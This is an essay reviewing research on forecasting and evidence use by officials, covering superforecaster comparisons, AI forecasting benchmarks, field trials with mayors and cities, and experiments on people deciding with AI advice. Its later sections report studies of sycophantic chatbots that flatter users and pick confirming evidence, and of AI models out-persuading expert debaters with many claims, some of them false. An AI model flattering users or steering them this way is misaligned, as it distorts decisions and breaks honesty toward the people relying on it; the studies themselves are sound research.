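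The correlation of 0.52 is weaker evidence than it looks, because readers and report writers were professionals looking at the same events, and their views would overlap even if the readers were perfectly fair. Mandel's other finding is stronger. The readers' own forecasts, which they made alone, had an average Brier score of 0.194, almost the same as the market's 0.188, and improved to 0.150 after they read the reports. If individual analysts could match the market, the study gives little reason to think that the crowd made the market better. The reports may have looked worse mainly because turning prose into numbers loses information. Mandel thinks the data neither establish nor rule out an advantage for the market, and recommends giving the same questions to analysts and to the market from the start.

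Even so, the prose was sometimes unclear. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers' estimates of what the report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more. Two ministers could read such a report and disagree about whether a crisis was likely.

The market, like the reports, exaggerated the chance that events would happen. Stastny and Lehner's results imply that only about 18 of the 99 events did. Someone who had answered 18 percent to every question would have had a Brier score of about 0.15 and beaten both the market and the reports. Nobody knew that rate in advance, so the comparison is unfair, but it shows how large the exaggeration was. The market could still tell likely events from unlikely ones. All six events that it put above 80 percent took place, and only one of the 33 that it put at 20 percent or less. But only four of the 15 events that it put between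 60 and 80 percent happened, so a leader who took those numbers literally would have prepared for a lot of crises that never came. An agency that scores its forecasts can correct this kind of error, which is hard even to notice when forecasts are published only as prose.

### The 30 percent claim

Superforecasters owe much of their fame to the claim that they beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30 percent. David Ignatius reported this about the top forecasters in a forecasting tournament in the *Washington Post* in 2013, citing a participant in the project. Academic papers and forecasting enthusiasts repeated versions of the claim for years.

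*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, found that the main evidence was a comparison by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. It covered 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's entry was about 35 percent more accurate than the classified market, but it combined forecasts from ordinary forecasters as well as superforecasters. The method weighted forecasters by past accuracy and other traits, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. Goldstein's team chose this method after seeing the scores, although several other methods scored within 2 percent of it.

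The analysts' forecasts had no such treatment. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), which two of Arb's researchers wrote, reports that the project's own prediction market beat the analysts' market by only about 10 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler replied for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. They agreed that there are no data comparing superforecasters alone with the analysts. But they pointed out that a year later, a prediction market of only superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts by 35 percent. This makes it plausible that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts too. However, this inference relies on results from two years with different questions,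 and the company sells superforecasters' services.

The smaller result is still surprising, because outsiders using public information did about as well as people who could read intercepted messages. It is less clear that they matched experts, since the people with access might have been trading outside their fields. One commenter on Arb's review gave the example of a specialist on the Horn of Africa trading on the price of the rouble for fun. An agency that wanted the other 25 percentage points could apply the same algorithm to its own analysts' forecasts.

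Other comparisons suggest that people with both forecasting skill and subject expertise forecast best. The Institute for Progress describes a project on 217 questions about infectious disease, in which experienced forecasters were 3 percent more accurate than the average expert and experts with forecasting experience did best. Sometimes secret information also helps. US intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, but users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did not put the probability above 50 percent until mid-February. Days before Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv, forecasters gave the troops only a 15 percent chance of entering the city.

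### AI forecasters

Few ministers will ever have a team of superforecasters, so the accuracy of AI forecasters matters a lot. It has improved quickly. In 2022, language models forecast far less accurately than people. By mid-2025, leading models appeared to beat the human crowd on 464 Metaculus questions, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025). Models had struggled to approach the crowd's accuracy a year earlier. A group of expert forecasters was still significantly more accurate than the models.

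Later results come from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of people and AI models. Its questions come from prediction markets and from datasets such as economic statistics. As of March 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led on both kinds. On the market questions, their Brier score was about 0.039, and the best AI's was 0.059. A forecaster would get those scores by always assigning a probability of about 80 percent and 76 percent, respectively, to the outcome that occurred.

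Good Judgment describes the AI's error as about 50 percent larger, which is true but makes the gap sound more dramatic. The company has an interest in the comparison, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so these figures don't show whether AI or superforecasters are more accurate now. The ranking may not matter much to most users. A minister's office without superforecasters would be choosing between an AI forecast and its current methods, which may produce only a vague statement that something "cannot be ruled out". An AI forecaster slightly less accurate than the best human forecasters could still be a large improvement if it can answer a thousand questions in a morning.

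### What the tests leave out

ACE questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none in the first two years lasted much more than 14 months. Many decisions about AI depend on what will happen over several years. Accuracy over three months is some evidence of accuracy over five years, because both require weighing evidence sensibly, but nobody knows how quickly better forecasters lose their advantage as the period gets longer.

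Unprecedented events are another gap. In the training study, the habit most closely associated with accuracy was comparing a question with similar past cases, but few such cases would exist for the first AI system able to do most AI research. Forecasters could still compare it with earlier technologies or with how quickly companies had adopted weaker systems, though most of their effort would go into choosing among those comparisons.

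Leaders also need to know what will happen if they act. ACE included some conditional questions, but only one of the possible conditions comes true, so the forecasts for the others can't be scored. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose forecasters give a 30 percent chance of a serious AI incident next year if a government passes a safety law and 10 percent if it doesn't. These forecasts could be perfectly calibrated even if the law reduces the risk, because governments may be more likely to pass such laws when they have already seen alarming signs. To choose well, the leader needs to know how much the law itself would change the risk, which ordinary forecasting questions don't measure.

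The usefulness of a forecast also depends on the choice of question. In the first year of ACE, one question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters initially put the probability at about 20 percent and gradually lowered it. Then a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, so the answer was yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, where 2 is the worst possible score, and did worse than untrained people working alone. An official who wanted to know the risk of war between navies would have learned very little from either the forecast or the outcome.

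Tournament forecasters could also skip questions they didn't like, but a minister often can't, and she may need an explanation more than a number. The Institute for Progress quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on the British government's response to COVID-19. According to Story, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, said that some of the most useful material he received explained how the situation worked and what the options were, rather than forecasting what would happen.

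Stastny and Lehner's study contains some evidence for this view. After reading a report, the five analysts sometimes moved their own forecast in the opposite direction to the one the report implied. They did this 37 times, and 32 of those changes made the forecast more accurate. The analysts seem to have found the reports' descriptions of what was driving events more useful than the reports' conclusions. The number of cases is small and the researchers were not looking for this pattern, but it suggests that a tool that returns only a probability would leave out useful information.

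Scenario planning, which is supposed to provide that kind of understanding, has barely been tested. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* summarises an evidence review that found robust support for human forecasting and statistical prediction but little for scenario planning and related methods. Scenario planners have shown little interest in measuring whether their methods work. fp21, which campaigns for better use of evidence in foreign policy, treats this as a reason for caution and more research, since nobody has shown that the methods fail either.

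### Forecasts of AI progress

For AI policy, the most relevant test is whether people can forecast AI itself. In its review, Arb estimated a 40 percent chance that expertise substantially improves forecasts about machine learning, and suggested recruiting AI researchers who enjoy forecasting rather than relying on generalists. However, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

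These errors are less damning than the same number of unrelated mistakes would be, because one year of faster-than-expected AI progress can make forecasts about mathematics, coding and science tests all turn out too low. Benchmark scores can also rise much faster than AI's effects on the economy, so experts who were wrong about test scores may still be right about jobs. But the direction of the error matters, because a leader who planned around the median expert's forecast would have expected more time to prepare than she had.

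She could try to correct for this by assuming faster progress than experts predict. That would have helped with the recent benchmarks. But it might make her forecasts worse if progress slowed, or if she applied the same correction to the chance of a catastrophe, where no comparable record shows whether experts' estimates are too high or too low.

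## Experiments that put evidence in front of officials

Researchers can test whether evidence changes officials' actions by giving it to some officials, chosen at random, and comparing what they do with what the rest do. The test needs enough officials to compare as groups, because nobody can observe what a particular minister would have done without a forecast.

Changes in officials' beliefs are the easiest outcome to measure. Some researchers also ask officials to choose between policies in a survey or an exercise. Only a few check whether governments then adopted a different policy, which can take years and many phone calls. This check matters because an official can change her mind in a survey without any change in her government's policy.

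### How officials read a new study

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In the experiment on beliefs, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, predicted how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own towns. The researchers then offered them the results of studies from Jamaica, Colombia and the United States. Officials could get a result by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the US, and on average they were willing to give up roughly $36 worth.

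On average, officials who saw a result moved their estimates about 30 percent of the way towards it. Someone who had expected a gain of 10 points and read about a gain of 20 would typically end up at about 13. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all. Officials gave larger studies more weight, but less than they should have. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, so under standard statistical assumptions it should have had about 11 times as much weight relative to an official's earlier opinion, but officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

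In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked for bias in how people respond to evidence. They surveyed 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were government policymakers, and the rest were development agency staff and researchers. Respondents gave probabilities for the possible effects of a welfare programme, saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, and revised their probabilities. The odds that a respondent gave the new results more weight than her earlier opinion were about twice as high when the results were better than expected.

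Respondents also paid too little attention to margins of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that someone with both biases who read six typical studies would overestimate a programme's effectiveness by about 9 percent, and that her range of plausible effects would be 31 percent too narrow. A leader with the same habits would accept forecasts of an AI system's benefits more readily than forecasts of its dangers, and would be too sure of both.

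The evidence that politicians favour good news is weak. In Vivalt and Coville's survey, the preference for good news was small and not statistically significant among answers that fell between ignoring the new results and adopting them completely, and only 55 percent of answers did. Hjort and colleagues, whose sample contained far more politicians, found no such preference. If anything, the officials they studied gave slightly less weight to news that confirmed their earlier opinion.

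That is encouraging, but few mayors had anything to lose from the truth about early childhood programmes. When the answer threatens their party or their plans, people are more likely to engage in motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to reach a conclusion they already want. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) describes an emerging consensus that policymakers do this to justify their initial choices, citing work by Baekgaard and others. An AI company leader reading a forecast about her own product has much more at stake than the mayors did.

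### Choices made in an exercise

Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 of their respondents to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen respondent's allocation. Respondents who saw larger estimated effects for cash transfers gave 7 percentage points more of the money to them. Respondents also took uncertainty into account. Those who saw wider margins of error gave 8 percentage points less to cash transfers and more to research.

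Mehmood and colleagues produced a much larger change, but with far more effort. They worked with a Pakistani academy that trains the roughly 200 people a year who pass a competitive exam for senior government posts. The researchers call these trainees deputy ministers, though they were only entering the service. By lottery, the researchers gave some trainees a textbook on telling causes from correlations and the others a self-help book. Each group watched lectures by its book's author, wrote graded essays and discussed how to apply the book at work.

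The officials then chose between treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms and building school computer labs, both of which the government was considering at the time. They read a summary of a randomised trial on the long-run benefits of deworming and chose again. Among those who had taken the statistics course, support for deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. Support didn't rise among the others, and some shifted their beliefs in the opposite direction. The researchers had suggested choosing the computer labs, so a wish to please them can't easily explain the result.

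This training comes closer to what supporters of reasoning tools want than a single briefing does, because it changed how officials handled evidence they saw later. But it also made them willing to pay much more for randomised trials and about half as much for data showing only correlations. Nobody can run a randomised trial of releasing an AI system more capable than any before it, so officials with this training might trust forecasts about such a system less.

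Other kinds of help may transfer better. Vivalt and Coville report that other researchers have had some success with structured deliberation, combining the results of several studies, and decision aids. These simple reasoning tools seem to help officials interpret evidence, but that doesn't mean they change what governments do.

### Whether the policy changed

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment measured policy. In late 2016, at a convention in Brasília for mayors about to start a new term, they invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor explained that in several trials, including one in Peru, reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. The instructor also gave the mayors a short summary to take home. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

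Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 percent sent reminders to taxpayers. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points.

The mayors who came were younger and more likely to have degrees than those who stayed away, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't. The difference was about 4 points, and attributing it entirely to the 38 percent who came gives the 10-point estimate. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 21. But tax officials reported roughly the same increase as mayors did, so the mayors probably weren't just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear.

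It is less clear whether the research itself persuaded the mayors. The instructor had told them that letters raised tax payments by about 12 percent. When interviewers later asked officials to estimate this effect, those in uninvited municipalities were off by an average of 7 percentage points, and a mayor's attendance reduced this error by only 1.4 points. Some mayors may have adopted the letters just because they learned that such letters existed, or because they trusted the organisation that arranged the session. Hjort and colleagues can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. If so, a leader's trust in whoever brings her a forecast may matter more than the quality of the reasoning behind it.

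The Brazilian mayors heard about other people's trials, but governments can also fail to act on their own. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Each trial tested a small change to a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about unpaid traffic fines. The cities later adopted only 27 percent of the changes, even though most were cheap and city staff had helped design them and had dealt with any legal or political obstacles beforehand.

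| Trials | Share the city adopted |
|---|---|
| The change made things worse | 25% |
| It helped, but not significantly | 25% |
| It helped significantly | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| The city's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| The contact still worked there | 33% |
| The trial created a new letter or email | 12% |
| The trial changed an existing one | 67% |

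After trials of letters, cities were barely more likely to adopt a change that had clearly worked than one that had backfired. The best predictor of adoption by far was whether the city had already been sending the letter before the trial. Adoption rates were 55 percentage points higher for existing letters than for new ones, while academics and people who run such trials had predicted a difference of 11 points.

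DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, whereas someone has to decide to keep sending a letter created for the trial and assign staff to the job. Cities that didn't adopt a new letter sent nothing. Whether a trial used a new or existing letter wasn't random, so some other difference between the trials could explain the gap. But the gap was just as large within the same city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send.

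The claim that evidence has little influence on what cities adopt is less well supported than the claim that routine matters. Cities adopted 38 percent of the changes with the largest effects and 17 percent of those with the smallest. With only about 24 trials in each group, that difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the size of the benefit matters a lot.

DellaVigna and colleagues found that when staff said years later that they remembered a trial's result, they were right in 14 of 15 cases, so they hadn't simply forgotten the results. The researchers also asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes. A key answer was for decision-makers to make adoption a priority, while stronger evidence was among the options they considered least helpful.

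### Why the results differ

Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap and uncontroversial, and expect beliefs to change policy less readily when a policy is expensive or politically sensitive. A low price may be necessary for evidence to have the effect it had in Brazil, but it isn't sufficient. The American letters were also cheap and uncontroversial, and most of them fell out of use.

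Existing routines explain more. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had been more persuasive in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though they acknowledge that another model could also explain the pattern. The Brazilian session also reached mayors directly, and they could order their staff to send the letters, whereas many of the American staff were waiting for someone senior to take an interest. Only mayors interested enough to give up 45 minutes of a busy convention attended.

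How long the help lasts could also matter. The mayors needed to hear about reminder letters only once, because the advice would still be good two years later. Advice about AI goes out of date in months, and a leader may need to revise the same decision several times. None of these researchers gave officials a tool they could keep consulting. Adoption was higher in cities where the original contact had stayed, which weakly suggests that continuity helps, although stable departments may be better at adopting changes anyway.

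### Experiments with evidence about AI

Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma, in *How Do Organizations Learn?*, tested how research on the effects of generative AI spreads inside the World Bank. They randomly varied whether senior or junior staff received the findings. The findings spread significantly further when senior staff received them, as measured by how much people engaged with the material and what their colleagues remembered. The trial's registration, *AI at the World Bank* (2026), dates the experiment to the winter of 2023–24 and lists attitudes towards AI as the main outcome. The experiment supports directing evidence to senior staff, but it concerns what staff knew and thought, not what the bank did.

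*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports an experiment in Pakistan that randomly assigned elite civil servants to workshops on AI. Those who took part became more willing to adopt AI and allocated more money to digitisation. Training in activism for AI fairness reduced both. Members of the public also rated the efforts of AI-trained officials more highly, especially in land disputes. DellaVigna and colleagues list the same team's 2022 study of 301 officials among studies of hypothetical adoption, so the funding decisions may not have moved real budgets.

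Officials' views on AI therefore seem fairly easy to change, whether by someone with an accurate forecast or someone with a product to sell. We can't tell whether either course improved the officials' judgement, because nobody knows how much Pakistan should spend on digitisation. The two courses pushed officials in opposite directions, which makes Goldhaber's worry about AI companies tilting the advice their systems give more plausible.

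### From town halls to presidents and AI companies

Brazilian mayors are better stand-ins for a president than the trainee officials in Pakistan or the staff at World Bank workshops. Although their towns average only about 21,000 people, voters elect them directly, and they have considerable personal power over the policies that municipalities control.

But the staff matter too. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like their respondents. If an adviser overstates good news or ignores a wide margin of error, even a minister who reads the briefing carefully will start from a distorted summary. A tool that improved the adviser's work could therefore help a minister who never used it.

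The closest evidence on national governments comes from a study of China by Wang and Yang, which DellaVigna and colleagues cite in their literature review. The central government tried out 633 policies in some regions and extended 54 percent of them to the whole country. That is twice the American cities' rate, but the choice of regions and extra effort by local politicians probably biased the results, so the high adoption rate doesn't show that the government was learning the right lessons.

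The profit motive doesn't guarantee that companies will act on evidence either. The same overview includes a US car rental firm where none of the 10 sites adopted a tested pricing method. Of 132 football makers in Pakistan, 14 percent adopted a more efficient way of making balls after seeing evidence for it. Adoption was higher at 17 Indian textile firms, whose plants were using 46 percent of 38 management practices nine years after consultants introduced them. AI companies are younger than these firms and probably change their routines faster, though that is a guess.

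If routine matters as much to an AI company as it does to a city, a forecast is more likely to be used when it informs a decision the company already makes regularly. A company that reviews the risks of every model before release can add a probability to that review, much as a city can reword a letter it already sends. A company without such a review would first have to create one, and until then even an excellent forecast could go unused.

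The mayors had also told the researchers that they were keen to raise more tax revenue, and the letters they learned about in the session were a cheap way to do so. Some forecasts about AI will also fit what leaders already want, such as a warning that a cheap security measure would prevent an embarrassing theft. But a leader who acted on a forecast that a model is too dangerous to release would have to give up revenue, and perhaps her company's competitive position. None of these experiments tested whether officials would act on evidence that went so directly against their own interests.

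Because there are so few AI leaders, briefing them may also change no decisions at all. An organisation that invites 1,000 mayors can expect 40 to change a policy if its success rate is 4 percent. If it briefs 10 AI leaders with the same success rate, and their decisions are independent, the chance that even one changes a decision is only about one in three. A trusted adviser who works with a leader for years might do far better than a single session at a convention, and one changed decision about AI could matter more than 40 about tax letters.

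But the benefit of acting on evidence can depend on what other leaders do. A mayor who sends reminder letters puts her town at no disadvantage, and it gets the full benefit even if neighbouring towns don't copy her. In the earlier example of two AI companies, however, one company pausing alone reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 20 to 18 percent.

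## Experiments on people deciding with AI advice

The officials in Brazil and Pakistan received evidence chosen and summarised by someone else. An AI adviser can also answer follow-up questions and adapt its replies to the person asking. This could make the advice more useful, but also make it easier for a leader to get the answer she was hoping for.

### Forecasting with an assistant

In the best-known trial, run in November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people from an online research platform to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone could chat with an AI assistant. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, which was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed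 not to forecast.

Users' average error was 24 percent lower with the helpful assistant and 28 percent lower with the biased one than in the control group. The researchers had also asked each assistant for its own forecasts. This table gives users' errors in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

| Quantity | Helpful assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Users' error, weak assistant | Users' error, helpful assistant | Users' error, biased assistant |
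|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing power | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
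| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

People didn't just copy the biased assistant. Its forecast for flights was 46 percent too high, but its users had the smallest errors in the table. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. Bad advice still seems to have hurt their accuracy. On migrants, where the biased assistant's forecast was nearly six times the true figure, its users did only slightly better than the control group, and on the rouble they did worse.

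The bitcoin question explains why the biased assistant did as well as the helpful one overall. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and their forecasts were far too low. The biased assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the helpful assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the biased one by 29 percent, but the researchers decided to run this analysis only after seeing the results.

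The trial shows that a strong assistant is better than a weak one. It had no group without AI, so it can't show that either is better than no assistant, though the researchers think assistants are unlikely to do harm overall. They also think people may eventually add little to an AI's forecasts, as happened in chess.

Later studies have not settled much. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) put 78 students and local adults in Berkeley into 26 teams, 14 of which could use a language model. It concludes that the users' own abilities predicted forecast accuracy, but the model's test scores did not. Some people adopted the model's answer with little thought, some used it to check a guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. Because they chose these styles themselves, the study can't show that teaching a minister a better style would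 help her.

Better forecasts may also fail to improve the results people care about. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a bakery where AI support made forecasts of the next day's sales more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. The summary gives no reason, but the bakery may have responded to the forecasts by baking less and lost customers when it sometimes ran out.

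According to Dataconomy (2025), executives in a 2025 experiment in *Harvard Business Review* forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either discussed it in small groups or consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone. After both groups revised their forecasts, the ChatGPT users were overconfident, and their forecasts were more optimistic and less accurate than those of the executives who had talked to each other.

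One group used ChatGPT alone while the other talked with colleagues, so the result could mean that ChatGPT made executives' judgement worse, that talking with peers made it better, or both. A group that used ChatGPT and then discussed its answers would have been more like a real boardroom. A single month of share prices is also a poor test of judgement, because an optimist's forecast can look good or bad depending on which way the price happened to move.

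### Too much trust and too little

Suppose a minister puts the chance of a serious AI incident next year at 10 percent, and her AI adviser puts it at 30. She is relying on the adviser too little if she moves only to 12 when its record is much better than hers, and too much if she moves all the way to 30 when its record is worse. But if she mentions her own estimate when she asks, and the adviser goes along with her and answers 11, she will end up close to 10 percent almost regardless of how much she trusts it.

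These failures need different remedies. Training her to be more sceptical would help if she trusts a bad adviser, but would do harm if she already ignores a good one. If she didn't get an independent estimate, changing how much she trusts the adviser won't give her one.

Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"?* that relying too much on AI is a serious danger when governments decide whether to go to war. People tend to accept computer-generated recommendations (automation bias), and fluent chatbots may strengthen this tendency by seeming to deliberate as a person would. Leaders may also be tempted to hand over responsibility for a terrible decision. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, but it identifies a motive that online volunteers forecasting the rouble would not have.

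The limited evidence from simulated crises suggests the opposite problem. In a 2024 exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, participants delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. A careful leader may be right to do this, but the delay could be fatal if missiles are on their way. The exercise doesn't show whether participants would have decided better or faster without AI.

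Discussion with other people is a promising way to reduce over-reliance on AI advice. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) had online recruits discuss their judgements in a chat room, in messages of at most 50 words. Some talked to each other, and others saw arguments written by two language models. The study found that people corrected themselves through debate. It also cites Abels and Lenaerts, who found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but the people's answers varied more.

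That benefit could shrink if everyone asks the same AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that private use of a single, authoritative AI source could make forecasters' errors more alike. A minister might not know that her advisers' estimates contained similar errors for this reason. Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether the group's median forecast became less accurate and got mixed results, which again depended on the bitcoin question.

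There is less to report on under-reliance. One plausible remedy is to let people edit the advice rather than only accept or reject it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested messages to people in heated political conversations, who could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. But every user could edit the suggestions, so the trial can't show whether being able to do so made them more willing to take good advice.

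### Advisers that agree with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user. Human analysts also feel pressure to please the leaders they serve, but a chatbot can please every user at any hour. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, if she doesn't realise that the chatbot is choosing evidence to fit her views.

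Suppose a minister thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company passes 90 percent of safety inspections and a careless one passes 60 percent. She asks an AI adviser for evidence, and it gives her three inspections that the company passed. If the adviser picked them at random, she should now be 77 percent sure the company is careful. But if she had said she thought the company was careful, and the adviser looked for inspections that fitted her view, it could have found three passes whether the company was careful or careless. In that case she should stay at 50 percent.

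Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle. They told 557 online participants that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants guessed the rule in each of three rounds, and a chatbot gave them another sequence between rounds. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule.

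With the ordinary chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, only 5.9 percent of people found the rule. A chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses did about as badly (8.4 percent), and users' confidence rose by a similar amount with both. When the chatbot gave random even numbers and ignored people's guesses, 29.5 percent found the rule, compared with 14.1 percent when it deliberately contradicted their guesses.

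A forecasting tool could copy this remedy by gathering evidence before it has any information about the user's views. This would be harder to do well outside a puzzle, because nobody has a complete list of facts about an AI company to sample from at random. Even with random sequences, about 70 percent of people failed to find the rule.

A larger experiment is more encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting the stock market and choosing public policies. People first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to have no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

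The ordinary model was sycophantic. It gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. But talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings. The choices of people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

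Making the model more sycophantic weakened the benefit, but people who used it still did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. That would also explain the very different result in the number puzzle, where the chatbot's sequences were the only new evidence. When those sequences merely confirmed a guess, the user had nothing else to learn from. Someone choosing investments may never have considered diversification, and even a flattering chatbot might bring it up. Advisers who have worked on AI policy for years have fewer such gaps in their knowledge, so they might benefit less.

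Experiments also differ in how much they find people like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but also made them trust the model more. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make their models either more or less sycophantic.

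### Finding words that a group can accept

Important decisions about AI usually involve several people who disagree, and a chatbot that advises each of them separately won't resolve that. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to help with this, known as the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in five steps:

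1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a political or social question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts how strongly the members would endorse each draft, and the system selects one likely to win broad agreement.
4. The members read it and write critiques.
5. The system uses the opinions and the critiques to produce a revised statement.

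The study involved 5,734 people in the UK. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements.

The groups were also less divided afterwards, so some people had changed their minds. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the critiques led to statements that won more approval, even allowing for the extra time and effort people had put in. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give minority views too much weight.

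None of this shows that the groups judged the issues better. The system selects statements that people are likely to endorse, and people can endorse a statement that is false or too vague to act on. Suppose six ministers disagree about whether to make AI companies delay a dangerous model. All six might sign a statement that innovation and safety both matter without settling whether to require the delay. The group could also converge on the wrong answer if five of them think the danger is negligible and the sixth has seen alarming test results.

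*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* discusses a philosophical objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. AI can help a conversation without producing agreement. In Argyle and colleagues' trial, the AI assistant improved the quality of political conversations and made people more willing to let opponents speak, but did not change their policy positions on average. A cabinet might gain more from hearing out a dissenting minister than from producing a statement everyone can sign.

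### Advice that steers

An AI that advises a leader can also push her towards a conclusion someone else has chosen. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI models and people were when arguing for positions on UK policy in text conversations. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

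The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When people had a £1 bonus that they could give to charity, chatting with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and chatting with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage in political arguments. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

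The longer replies contained more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the AI had to write like a human. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

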